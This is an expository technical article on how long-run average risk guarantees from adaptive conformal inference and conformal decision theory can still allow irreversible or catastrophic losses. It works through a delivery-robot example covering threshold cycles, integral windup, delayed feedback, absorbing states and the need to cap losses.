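# Irreversible and catastrophic losses under long-run average risk guarantees

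## What a long-run average risk guarantee promises

A long-run average risk guarantee is a proof about an automated decision-maker that adjusts itself as it runs. The proof shows that the average loss the system actually incurs approaches a chosen target, or stays below it, as the number of decisions grows. Such proofs began in statistical forecasting, and researchers have since extended them to systems that act on their forecasts, such as mobile robots and trading programs.

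Suppose a delivery robot drives along pavements among pedestrians. In each round, it receives an input (camera images, its own position and a forecast of where the people nearby will walk) and makes a decision, here a short stretch of path and a speed. The operator sees the outcome only afterwards and scores it with a number called the loss: 0 if nobody had to step aside, 0.2 if the robot passed uncomfortably close to someone, and 1 for a collision. The operator also chooses a target ε for the average loss per round, say 0.05. A control parameter, λ, sets how boldly the robot plans. It keeps wide distances and often waits when λ is low, and cuts through crowds when λ is high. Nobody knows beforehand which value of λ will meet the target, and the right value may differ between a quiet morning and a market day, so a rule has to keep correcting λ while the robot drives.

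### From prediction sets to decisions

The rule derives from adaptive conformal inference, a forecasting method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The forecaster issues a prediction set, a range of values that should contain the true answer, and records an error (err = 1) whenever the answer falls outside it. Older conformal methods set the width of the range from past forecasting mistakes, and their guarantee needs exchangeable data, meaning that every reordering of the data would have been equally likely. Data on prices, weather and crowds are rarely exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès kept the older method but let its nominal error level change each round: α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)), where α is the error rate the user wants and γ is a small step size. After an error the method aims for a wider set, and after a success for a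 slightly narrower one. They proved that after T rounds the realized error rate differs from α by at most (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(Tγ), whatever the data. With the values they used in their own tests, α(1) = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, which gives little information in the first couple of thousand rounds and falls below 0.02 by round ten thousand.

Two years later Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, applied the same correction to the decision itself and did without the prediction set. Their reason was practical. A wrong forecast about a pedestrian on the far side of the square counts as an error for a prediction set, yet it makes no difference to the robot's path, and a robot that widens its safety margins after every such error soon cannot move. Their conformal controller looks only at the loss:

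λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η · (ε − ℓ(t))

Here ℓ(t) is the loss in round t, a number between 0 and 1, and η is a positive step size. A loss above the target lowers λ and makes the next decision more cautious, while a loss below the target raises λ a little. (In their robot-navigation test the sign is the other way round, and a larger λ means more caution.)

Suppose the delivery robot runs for three rounds, with ε = 0.05, η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0.5. In round 2 the robot brushes a pedestrian's bag, and the operator grades the incident 0.6.

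| Round | λ before | Loss | Change in λ | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | +0.005 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.6 | −0.055 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.02 | +0.003 | 0.453 |

Each round without any loss raises the robot's boldness by 0.005, so it takes eleven such rounds to undo the drop from round 2. The average loss so far is about 0.21, four times the target. This does not contradict the theorem, which barely limits the average loss over so few rounds.

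### The theorem and its condition

For every possible sequence of inputs and outcomes, the average loss over the first t rounds exceeds the target by at most a fixed quantity divided by t:

average loss over rounds 1 to t ≤ ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K) / t

The inequality holds for every t from K onwards, and its proof is a short calculation that tracks λ. Here λ(1) is the starting value of λ, and η is the step size. The values λ_safe and K come from a condition that Lekeufack and colleagues call "eventually safe". A system meets it if there are a setting λ_safe, a number of rounds K and a loss level ε_safe such that whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K rounds in a row, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε_safe, no matter what inputs and outcomes arrive. The theorem also requires that ε_safe be no higher than the target ε, and that λ(1) be no more than η below λ_safe. Without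 the requirement on λ(1), the excess over ε still shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

The theorem includes K because machines have momentum. A robot in the middle of a crowd cannot get clear of it in one round, even at its most cautious setting, but it may in five. Earlier proofs of this kind required K = 1. Suppose the delivery robot has λ_safe = 0 and K = 5. The fixed quantity is then 0.5/0.1 + 5 = 10, and the theorem caps the average loss at 0.15 after 100 rounds, 0.06 after 1,000 and 0.051 after 10,000. A larger step size would lower these caps but make the robot's behaviour swing more from one round to the next.

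How hard the condition is to meet depends on the application. It is trivial for prediction sets, because a forecaster can always include every possible outcome and never be wrong. For a robot, it depends on the physical world, and Lekeufack and colleagues say that a safe decision rule may not exist and that establishing one takes knowledge of the domain. Even standing still may not be safe, because a pedestrian can walk into a stationary robot, as sometimes happened in their simulations. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024), which extends the method to groups of agents without a central controller, also assumes an eventually safe controller before stating the bound.

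A setting can count as "safe" and still cause a severe loss in a single round, because the condition only limits the average loss over K rounds. For example, with K = 20 and ε_safe = 0.05, the robot's most cautious setting would qualify even if it produced a full collision once in every 20 rounds and no loss in the other 19.

### Why the guarantee is worth having

Unlike most statistical guarantees, the conformal controller's theorem assumes nothing about where the data come from. It holds even if an adversary knows the update rule, watches every round and picks each outcome to do as much damage as possible. It therefore also covers ordinary deployment problems, such as pedestrians who change their behaviour because a robot is coming, a forecasting model trained in another city, or a festival that fills the streets overnight. The controller needs only one number after each round and no model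 of these problems.

Gibbs and Candès gave an early indication that this matters on real data. They forecast the daily volatility of twelve stocks with a standard financial model and compared their adaptive method with a version that held its error level fixed. The fixed version failed badly on Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's error rate, averaged over two-year windows, stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. In the main text they plotted four stocks, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

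Lekeufack and colleagues give no guarantee about how much useful work the controller will do. If the surroundings are hostile or the forecasts are poor, the controller can meet its risk target by holding λ near the cautious end for as long as those conditions last, which makes the parcels late.

### Three promises that sound alike

If the robot's operator advertises a risk of "one in a thousand", a customer could read the claim in at least three ways. The first is that realized losses average 0.001 per round, so that over 10,000 rounds they add up to about 10, whether from ten collisions with a loss of 1 each or a thousand encounters with a loss of 0.01 each. The second is that in every round, given all that has happened so far, the chance of a loss is at most 0.001. The third is that the chance of anything terrible happening during the whole run is at most 0.001. The conformal controller's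 theorem guarantees the first, which implies neither of the others.

A risk guarantee for each step requires assumptions about the data. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that if the data are exchangeable, conformal prediction keeps the probability of an error at or below α in every round. Under mild technical conditions, errors in different rounds are also independent, so the long-run average holds as well. But a correct long-run average does not guarantee a low risk in every round. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) prove that a forecaster can have exactly the right average coverage while every set it issues is either empty or the entire number line. With α = 0.1, it might issue the entire line in nine rounds and the empty set in the tenth, so that its chance of an error is zero in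 the first nine rounds and certain in the last. Similarly, the robot could stand still for nineteen rounds and drive blind in the twentieth.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that beyond a certain point, controlling the average error rate more tightly makes the chance of error less steady from round to round. Suppose the data are well behaved and an ideal forecaster has exactly a 10% chance of error in every round. Over 10,000 rounds it makes about 1,000 errors, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000) = 30. Adaptive conformal inference in its threshold form, with scores between 0 and 1 and a fixed step size of 0.1, always keeps the count within 11 of 1,000. To do this, it must cancel some of the random variation by making errors more likely than 10% in some rounds and less likely in others.

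Gui and colleagues show that a long-run guarantee conflicts with accuracy at each step once the guarantee is strict enough. They require the realized error rate over T rounds to stay within κT^(−β) of the target on every data sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β means a stricter requirement. Up to β = 1/2, a suitable algorithm can meet the requirement and still match, in order of magnitude, the best achievable accuracy at each step when the data are independent draws from one source. Above 1/2, the accumulated error in the step-by-step probabilities must grow at least as fast as T^β for some such source. A fixed step size corresponds to β = 1, where the error per round does not shrink to zero. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves a long-run bound for arbitrary data when the step size shrinks over time, though the average then approaches its target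 more slowly. Operators therefore have to choose, because the version of the rule with the tightest average also has a risk that keeps fluctuating from round to round.

### Catastrophe, absorbing states and hazard

The promise about the whole run matters most when some harms are beyond repair. A catastrophe, as the term is used here, is a harm that later good performance cannot repair. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines catastrophes as irreparable errors, and gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. A related idea from probability theory is an absorbing state, which a system can enter but never leave, such as destruction or bankruptcy. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If the delivery robot kills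 a pedestrian and drives on, that is a catastrophe, but the robot has not entered an absorbing state. If it rolls into a canal and sinks, it has entered one, but an owner with forty other robots may regard the loss as an ordinary expense.

In the controller's ledger either event is a single entry of at most 1, because the theorem puts a cap on the loss in any one round. To track catastrophes a different quantity is necessary. The hazard is the probability of a catastrophe in one round, given that none has happened before. If h(1), h(2) and so on are the hazards of successive rounds, the probability of at least one catastrophe in T rounds is

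total catastrophe probability = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The system tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, whereas ordinary learning theory would add them up. The difference is large because a constant risk of 0.001 per round, though it looks small, gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 rounds and a chance above 99.99% within 10,000.

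Control engineers describe the same gap as one between stage-wise constraints, which limit the risk at each step, and mission-wide constraints, which limit it over the whole run. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, show that a mission of N steps stays safe throughout with probability at least S if each step is safe with probability at least (N − 1)/N + S/N. For 1,000 rounds and S = 0.999, this limits the robot's chance of failure in any one round to one in a million. The calculation adds up the risks of the steps, so it holds however the failures depend on one another, but it can be far stricter than necessary when failures tend to occur together. Wang and Gros consider the mission-wide constraint arguably more meaningful, but the stage-wise one easier to work with. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance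 Constrained Control Policies* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the dependence that a mission-wide constraint creates between steps. The best decision can depend on what happened earlier in the run as well as on the present state, so standard dynamic programming, which plans from the present state alone, no longer applies.

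## What the proof of the average bound allows

The proof behind the conformal controller's guarantee takes about half a page. Each round changes λ by η(ε − ℓ(t)), so the changes over T rounds add up to

λ(T+1) − λ(1) = η · (εT − total loss)

and dividing by ηT and rearranging gives the average:

average loss = ε + (λ(1) − λ(T+1)) / (ηT)

This equation holds for every possible sequence of losses, because it only restates the update rule. In the delivery robot's first three rounds, λ fell from 0.5 to 0.453, so the average loss is 0.05 + 0.047/(0.1 × 3), or about 0.21, as before. The average can exceed the target only if λ has fallen. The rest of the proof shows that λ cannot fall without limit.

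Lekeufack and colleagues use the "eventually safe" condition to show that λ never drops below a floor of λ_safe − Kη. Suppose it did, and consider the first round in which that happened. One round can lower λ by at most η, so λ must have been below λ_safe in each of the K rounds before. The condition then limits the average loss over those rounds to ε_safe, which is no higher than ε, so λ cannot have ended the K rounds lower than it started. But then λ was already below the floor K rounds earlier, which contradicts the choice of the first such round. Substituting the floor for λ(T+1) in the equation gives the theorem.

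Gibbs and Candès had used the argument to bound the error rate of prediction sets from both above and below. Their parameter cannot go more than one step below 0, where the set includes everything and an error is impossible, or more than one step above 1, where the set is empty and an error is certain. The error rate therefore approaches the target. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) extended this to any bounded loss that is below the target for the full set and above it for the empty set.

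*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) gives the most general version. It shows that, with a constant step size, the average converges to its target if and only if the parameter grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It also points out that the individual terms of the average need not shrink. For the controller, each term is one round's loss minus the target, so the average loss can equal ε even if individual losses never get smaller.

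The proof uses only the sum of the losses. It does not depend on when they occur, whether the damage can be repaired, or how large any one loss is, as long as it stays under the cap. The examples that follow use a stricter target for the robot, ε = 0.01, with η = 0.1, λ(1) = 0.5, λ_safe = 0 and K = 5 as before. Over a million rounds, the theorem limits the total loss to 10,010. One collision with a loss of 1 raises the average by one millionth and uses up about a ten-thousandth of that total. Ten thousand such collisions would also be within the guarantee if the other 990,000 rounds had no losses.

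### The threshold cycle

Suppose the robot's surroundings never change. The robot harms nobody while λ is at or below 0.8, but whenever λ is higher, it cuts a certain corner too tightly and has a collision, with a loss of 1. Each harmless round raises λ by 0.001, and each collision lowers it by 0.099.

| Round | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 301 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 302 | 0.801 | 1 |
| 303 | 0.702 | 0 |
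| 401 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 402 | 0.801 | 1 |

From then on the robot has one collision in every 100 rounds, or 9,997 in the first million. The rule stores only the current λ, so it keeps no record that 0.801 was harmful. A smaller step size does not make collisions rarer. With η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.0001 per round and falls by 0.0099 after a collision, so it still takes 99 harmless rounds to recover. Step sizes that shrink over time keep λ closer to the threshold, but they do not make the crossings rarer either, because the error rate in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* still converges to the target.

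*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) explains this behaviour for a rule that is closely related to the conformal controller and adjusts the width of prediction sets. Each update uses only the latest error, but the width is proportional to the running sum of all past errors, measured against the target. After enough excess misses the rule forces a success, "and vice versa". Forcing a miss after too many successes is useful in forecasting, because a set that never misses is wider than it needs to be, but it makes a robot with a spotless record drive less cautiously until something goes wrong.

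The cycle persists even when the data are random. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* contains a proof for the easiest case, in which the data are independent draws from one source and the forecasting model never changes. With a constant step size and a rational target, the rule produces infinitely many sets that are certain to contain the answer and infinitely many that are certain to miss it. By chance, a run of successes eventually lasts long enough to move the threshold to the end of its range where the sets are certain to miss.

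How much the cycle matters depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss increases gradually with λ, the controller can stay near a setting where every round has a loss of about 0.01. If the loss can only be 0 or 1, an average of 0.01 means that one round in a hundred has a loss of 1.

An upper limit on λ can end the cycle. If the operator forbids values above 0.75, λ rises to 0.75 and stays there, and the robot has no collisions. A limit of 0.9 changes nothing, because λ never gets that high. The theorem still holds with either limit, provided the limit is not below λ_safe. Cutting off a rise can only leave λ lower than the plain rule would, so the equals sign in the equation for the average becomes "at most". The drawback is that the robot may do less work than its target allows. But to choose 0.75 rather than 0.9, the operator must know roughly where the danger begins, and part of the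 controller's appeal was that nobody needs to know this.

The limits in published controllers do not necessarily reflect knowledge of where harm begins. In a simulated factory, Lekeufack and colleagues keep λ, the speed of a conveyor belt, between 0 and 1, but at top speed the robot arm drops items at several times the target rate. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes a controller whose threshold cannot go below zero, which also limits how bold the controller can be but does not mark the point where harm begins.

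### The allowance from quiet periods

Suppose the robot now works nights in an empty business park, where even the boldest driving harms nobody. After 10,000 rounds without any loss, λ has risen by 10, from 0.5 to 10.5. Then a festival opens next door, and every round brings a full collision. Each collision lowers λ by 0.099, so it takes about 101 in a row to bring λ back to 0.5. The average loss over the whole run is then 101/10,101, slightly under 0.01, and the controller is on target. If the robot cannot drive any more boldly than it does at λ = 1, the first 95 collisions do not change how it drives.

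Prediction sets restrict this allowance because an empty set is always wrong, so the parameter corresponding to λ cannot keep rising indefinitely. The restriction can still be loose. With the target error rate of 0.1 and step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the parameter could rise to 1 during an easy enough period, and it would then take 200 consecutive errors to bring it back to 0.1.

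Control engineers call this effect integral windup. A controller that sums past errors keeps adding to the sum while its valve is fully open, and errors of the opposite sign must later cancel the excess. The usual remedy, called anti-windup, stops the sum from growing once the equipment is at its limit.

An upper limit on λ works the same way. With a limit of 1, the quiet nights can raise λ by only 0.5, the robot becomes more cautious after the first collision, and five collisions bring λ back to about 0.5. The limit has to apply to λ itself. If the designer restricts only the robot's speed and lets λ keep rising, the allowance builds up as before.

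Statisticians met the same problem when they studied companies that run one experiment after another and want few of their announced discoveries to be false. Many methods for this give the company a budget for risky claims, which grows with every discovery. In *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) use "piggybacking" to mean a string of bad decisions that uses budget built up in better times. The share of false discoveries then spikes, although the rate over the whole history stays under control. Their simulations produce such a spike when a period with many real effects is quickly followed by one with few.

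Their remedy is to discount the past, giving a decision made k tests ago a weight of δ^k, where δ is slightly below 1. *SCORE* (2026) extends this criterion to a newer family of tests. If the robot's controller discounted the past by 1% per round, it could never build up an allowance larger than one full loss, however long the quiet period (0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99² and so on adds up to 1). The theorem of Lekeufack and colleagues does not cover such a rule, so the operator would need a new proof.

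Errors also bunch together in real data. Feldman and colleagues ran their method on five data sets, including electricity prices, wind power and road traffic, and aimed for prediction intervals that miss 10% of the time. The intervals met this target on average, but the misses tended to come in consecutive runs. They measured this with a counter that rises by one with each miss and returns to zero after a success. The counter would average 1/9 for an ideal forecaster, but it averaged more for their method.

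They then used the counter itself as the loss in the update rule, which brought the counter's average down to the ideal value and kept the error rate within its target. A run of 20 misses now adds 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 to the total loss instead of 20. This penalizes long runs more heavily, but the rule still controls only an average, and the first miss adds no more loss than before.

### Correction after the harm

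The loss in round t first affects λ in round t + 1. This delay hardly matters if the robot brushes somebody's bag, but if it kills a pedestrian, the extra caution can protect only the people it meets afterwards.

In practice, feedback often arrives later than the next round. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) covers forecasts made h rounds ahead, where the newest usable error comes from the forecast made h rounds ago. Suppose the robot's operator learns of collisions only from complaints that arrive 20 rounds later. In the threshold example, λ then keeps rising after the first collision, and the robot has 21 collisions in a row before the first complaint lowers λ. As the other complaints arrive, λ falls to about −1.26, and the robot drives without harm for 2,079 rounds until λ crosses the threshold again. The robot therefore has 21 collisions in 2,100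 rounds, the same 1% rate as without the delay.

Angelopoulos and colleagues call their basic tracking rule "merely reactive" and add a second model that predicts the size of the next forecasting error. They tested the combination on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with intervals meant to contain the true number 80% of the time. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the original intervals missed the true number eight times and the corrected ones missed it three times.

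The added model could do this because it had learned from forecasting errors in other states, where the wave hit at about the same time. It would help less against a kind of accident that has not yet happened anywhere. The long-run theorem also holds no matter how poor the added model is, so the guarantee is no evidence that the system can predict trouble.

### What counts as a round

An eight-hour shift has 28,800 rounds if the robot decides once per second, and 288,000 if it decides ten times per second. The same collision on the pavement, with a loss of 1, adds 1/28,800 to the shift's average loss in the first case and 1/288,000 in the second. A target of ε = 0.01 allows a total loss of 288 per shift in the first case and 2,880 in the second.

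Lasting harms do not shrink in this way. If the robot crowds somebody for two seconds, at a loss of 0.2 per round, the incident adds the same amount to the average whether it fills 2 one-second rounds or 20 tenth-second rounds. Finer rounds therefore give sudden events, such as collisions, less weight relative to lasting ones. An operator can also lower the average by counting the hours the robot spends on its charger, even though this does not make the streets any safer.

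The obvious fix is to set an allowance per year or per shift and divide it by the number of rounds in that period. Lekeufack and colleagues do this for a simulated trading program whose investor accepts losses of 25% per year. The program trades hourly, and a year has 252 × 7 = 1,764 trading hours, so the target per round is 0.25/1,764, or about 0.00014. Trading every minute would lower the target per round but leave the yearly allowance unchanged.

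But the fixed quantity in the theorem does not shrink with the target. Even in a favourable case, with λ(1) = λ_safe and K = 1, the bound allows one full loss on top of εT. If a loss of 1 is the investor's whole stake, that equals four years of the allowance εT, and the bound would permit it in the first week. The rarer the harm an operator wants to limit, the longer the run must be before the theorem usefully restricts it.

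### Three ways to score an absorbing state

In the examples so far, the robot keeps driving after every collision. Suppose instead that it drives along a canal, and that above the threshold of 0.8 it takes the bend too fast and sinks. It starts at λ = 0.5, as before, and sinks in round 302 of a planned 10,000. The average loss then depends almost entirely on the losses the operator records for the remaining 9,698 rounds.

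| Entry for the rounds after the sinking | Average loss | λ at the end | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every round | 0.970 over 10,000 rounds | −959.4 | No |
| 0 in every round | 0.0001 over 10,000 rounds | 10.4 | Yes |
| None, because the run ends | 0.0033 over 302 rounds | 0.702 | Yes, for those 302 rounds |

Once the robot is in the canal, an operator who cares about undelivered parcels would record a loss of 1 in every later round. No value of λ changes this, so even K rounds at the most cautious setting have an average loss of 1. The system is therefore not eventually safe, and the theorem does not apply.

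This is easy to overlook, because Lekeufack and colleagues write their condition for rounds 1 to K. An engineer who checks it only for a robot on dry land will find that it holds, for instance with λ_safe = 0.5 and K = 1, and will conclude that the average after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.0101. It is actually 0.97. The proof needs the condition to hold for whichever K rounds come before λ falls below its floor, and the robot may spend those rounds at the bottom of the canal. No other proof could establish the bound here, because after the sinking λ falls by 0.099 in every round, in proportion to time, and the if-and-only-if result of Angelopoulos and colleagues on gradient equilibrium then rules out an average that settles at the target. To make the theorem apply, the engineers would have to keep the robot out of the canal at every value of λ, perhaps with a fallback that works from any position,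 and the safety would then come from the fallback.

An insurer might prefer to record the loss only once, since the robot can sink only once. The condition can then hold, and so can the guarantee. The average keeps improving after the robot has sunk, and λ climbs to 10.4, so the robot looks bold and almost faultless on paper. If the owner replaces the robot each time and the new one starts with the old value of λ, the threshold cycle returns, and the owner loses one robot in every 100 rounds.

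If the run simply ends, the theorem still holds for the 302 rounds that took place, whose average loss is a third of the target. It does not cover the 9,698 rounds that never happened, and the run is too short for the bound to become tight. Under all three ways of scoring, the proof does not give the probability that the robot would still be driving at the end, which the owner would have wanted to know beforehand.

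### Where an average is enough

None of these examples shows a mistake in the theorem. Lekeufack and colleagues claim only that their guarantee holds on average over the observed history. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that, without assumptions about the data, a forecaster who wanted the right coverage at every moment would have to issue infinitely wide intervals. Similarly, a robot that had to meet its risk limit at every moment might never leave its depot. An average guarantee is still achievable for arbitrary data, though methods with fixed settings can fail to meet even that.

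Some of the patterns above are unlikely, even though the theorem permits them. A hundred collisions in a row after a quiet period would require surroundings that suddenly become dangerous and stay dangerous however the robot drives. The threshold cycle is more worrying because it requires only steady surroundings and a harm that sets in abruptly.

Whether this matters depends on what the losses represent. When the arm above a conveyor belt drops an item, the factory loses one item. A hundred drops cost about a hundred times as much, whether they happen together or weeks apart, and a period with few drops can make up for one with many. A manager who accepts a few failures in a hundred wants the belt to speed up until it reaches that rate, so the controller is meant to creep towards failure here. Forecasts of electricity demand are similar if a miss means only that the supplier must buy extra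 power at a higher price.

In both cases the total harm really is the sum of the losses. On the delivery robot's scale, an uncomfortably close pass has a loss of 0.2 and a collision has a loss of 1, so a fatal collision adds as much to the sum as five close passes.

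## Why these guarantees need a cap on the loss

An operator who objects to this scale might assign a fatal collision a loss of 1,000,000 and leave the close pass at 0.2. The theorem of Lekeufack and colleagues then doesn't apply as stated, because the proof's lower bound on λ holds only for losses between 0 and 1.

A guarantee for every possible sequence has to assume a largest loss, the cap B, and a better proof would not remove this requirement. If round 1,000 brings a loss of 1,000,000, the average over the first 1,000 rounds is at least 1,000, however the controller reacts afterwards. The "eventually safe" condition does not prevent this, because it restricts losses only while λ is at or below λ_safe. Online methods for controlling CVaR also have to assume a cap.

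Other methods use data from before deployment to limit the expected loss. A theorem from 1956 shows that a designer cannot learn from such data how bad the worst harm can be.

### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Suppose a harm occurs with probability 1 in 10,000 per trial, and every other trial has a loss of 0. If a tester runs 1,000 trials, the chance that the harm never appears is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, and the tester then has a record of 1,000 zeros. That record is the same whatever the size of the harm, but the mean loss per trial depends on it. A harm of 10,000 gives a mean of 1, a harm of 1,000,000 gives a mean of 100, and a harm of a billion gives a mean of 100,000.

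Now suppose the tester has a method that turns any record into an upper limit on the mean loss, and that the limit is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of losses. Let U be the limit it gives for a record of 1,000 zeros. U must be infinite, because if it were finite, a harm larger than 10,000 × U would push the mean above U, and the method would be wrong in about 90% of such tests.

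R. R. Bahadur and L. J. Savage proved the general result. In the version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the data can take arbitrarily large positive and negative values. A method uses them to compute a range that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − α, for every distribution with a finite mean. Such a range must also contain any other given number with probability at least 1 − α, so its expected length is infinite. The proof adds to the true distribution a tiny probability of an enormous outcome, which moves the mean to any chosen number. With n data points, the chance that this outcome appears in the data is at most n times its probability, which can be made arbitrarily small by making the outcome larger.

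Losses usually cannot be negative, so a one-sided version matters more here. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) use past data to choose prediction sets whose expected loss stays below a target with high probability. In an appendix they consider upper limits on the expected loss that are correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean. Any such limit is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ, however many data points there are.

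If the loss is capped at B, a finite upper limit on the long-run average loss becomes possible. For 1,000 trials without any loss and 90% confidence, one of the inequalities that Bates and colleagues use (a tight form of Hoeffding's inequality) gives a limit of 0.0023 × B, which is 0.0023 if B is 1 and 2,300 if B is 1,000,000. The factor 0.0023 comes from the data, but the designer has to supply B, so if B is a guess, the limit is largely a guess as well.

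Bates and colleagues also derive a finite limit for unbounded losses by replacing the cap with a restriction on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a harm with probability p and no loss otherwise, this ratio is √((1 − p)/p), or about 100 in the example above. If the designer assumes that the ratio is at most 10, any such harm must have a probability of at least 1 in 101, so the designer has to know how rare the harm can be instead of how large.

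Bates and colleagues simulated heavy-tailed losses and estimated the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean from each sample. The resulting limit was correct as often as it should be, while one based on the normal approximation was too low far too often. But the ratio can't be estimated from a record of 1,000 zeros, because the standard deviation and the mean are both 0.

### Four ways to cap a loss

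Designers can clip large losses, divide all losses by the largest one, transform them, or count errors without regard to size. The table shows the loss that would be recorded under each method for three harms, whose sizes are given on the operator's original scale.

| Method | Harm of 1 | Harm of 10 | Harm of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Dividing by 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 1 |
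| Taking the arctangent | 0.785 | 1.471 | 1.571 |
| Counting each harm as one error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

**Clipping** replaces every loss above the cap with the cap. The theorem then holds for the clipped losses. The real average loss is higher by the average amount that clipping removes, and the theorem does not limit that amount.

Lekeufack and colleagues clip the loss in two of their three simulations. In the trading simulation, the loss is the money the program's decision lost that hour. A program that buys a share can lose at most what it paid. A program that sells short, betting that the price will fall, has no limit on its loss because the price can keep rising. If the cap is the whole stake and the price triples in an hour, the short seller loses twice the stake, but the clipped loss is only the stake. Clipping hardly matters in the simulation, where hourly returns have a standard deviation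 of about 0.5% and practically never come near such a cap, but real prices can jump much further.

In their robot simulation, the loss is the negative of the distance to the nearest person, and the target is an average distance of 2 metres. They clip this loss to the size of the video, which only limits the credit for staying far away. At the other end of the scale, a gentle touch and a crash at full speed both count as 0 metres. A collision is also easy to offset, since one round at 0 metres and one at 4 metres average 2 metres.

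**Dividing by the largest loss** keeps all harms in proportion. Lekeufack and colleagues say in a footnote that their framework works for any bounded loss, and that they use the range from 0 to 1 for simplicity. Bates and colleagues also set the bound to 1 "without loss of generality". Both are right if the designer knows the largest possible loss. If a loss exceeds the assumed maximum, the designer must clip it to that maximum or give up the theorem's guarantee.

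Dividing the losses also changes how strict a target looks. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a program lists possible diagnoses for a brain scan. Leaving a stroke off the list has a loss of 100, and leaving "normal" off the list for a healthy patient has a loss of 0.1. After division by 100, these losses become 1 and 0.001. A target of 0.01 then allows the program to miss a stroke in one of every hundred scans, although the number may look strict.

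*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extends conformal prediction from error rates to the expected value of any bounded loss that shrinks as the prediction set grows. For unbounded losses, the paper suggests in a footnote taking the arctangent of the loss, and says that controlling the transformed risk "may be enough in practice". The arctangent barely changes small losses and levels off below π/2 (about 1.571) for large ones, but a worse harm always gets a higher value.

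Taking the arctangent of each loss does not preserve averages. A harm of 1,000,000 with probability 0.001 has a mean of 1,000, but its mean arctangent is 0.001 × 1.571, or about 0.0016. A loss of 0.0016 in every round would have the same mean arctangent. Converting the target in the same way does not solve the problem. A target of 1 becomes arctan(1) = 0.785, and a harm of 1,000,000 could then occur in half of all rounds without pushing the average above the target. The transformation is reasonable only if the user does not much care whether a large loss is 10 or 1,000,000.

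Ordinary prediction sets count errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal prediction is the special case of their method in which the loss is 1 if the true answer lies outside the set and 0 otherwise. The loss by definition cannot exceed 1, so the designer does not have to guess a cap. But a volatility forecast that narrowly misses on a quiet day counts as much as one that misses a market crash, unless the update rule weights errors by their severity.

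### The price of an honest cap

Of the four methods, only division by the true maximum preserves the full relative size of a severe harm, but the guarantee then takes a very long time to become useful. Suppose the largest possible harm is 1,000,000 and the operator accepts an average loss of 1 per round. After division, the cap is 1 and the target is one millionth. The fixed quantity in the conformal controller's theorem was 10 for the delivery robot, so it adds 10/t to the bound after t rounds, or 10,000,000/t on the original scale.

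| Rounds | Bound on the average loss | Harms of 1,000,000 within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 101 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 10,000,000 | 2 | 20 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.1 | 110 |

The fixed quantity's contribution takes 10 million rounds to fall to the target. A robot that makes one decision per second needs about 347 eight-hour shifts to complete that many rounds.

A more cautious start shortens the wait but means the robot takes longer to reach λ_safe. If K = 1 and the operator starts λ one full step η below λ_safe, the fixed quantity is zero and the bound equals the target from the first round. But each harmless round raises λ by only a millionth of a step, because one harm of 1,000,000 uses up the allowance of a million rounds. The robot therefore needs a million harmless rounds to reach λ_safe.

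For methods that calibrate before deployment, the price of a large cap is more data. Conformal risk control takes n past examples and chooses the least cautious setting for which

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the examples) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target for the expected loss. The second term treats the next, unseen example as if it had the largest possible loss. With B = 1,000,000 and α = 1, this term alone exceeds the target unless the designer has at least 999,999 examples, even if all of them had a loss of 0. With fewer, the method has to use its most cautious setting. By comparison, Bates and colleagues found that their own method needs about 10,000 examples for a target of 0.001 when losses lie between 0 and 1.

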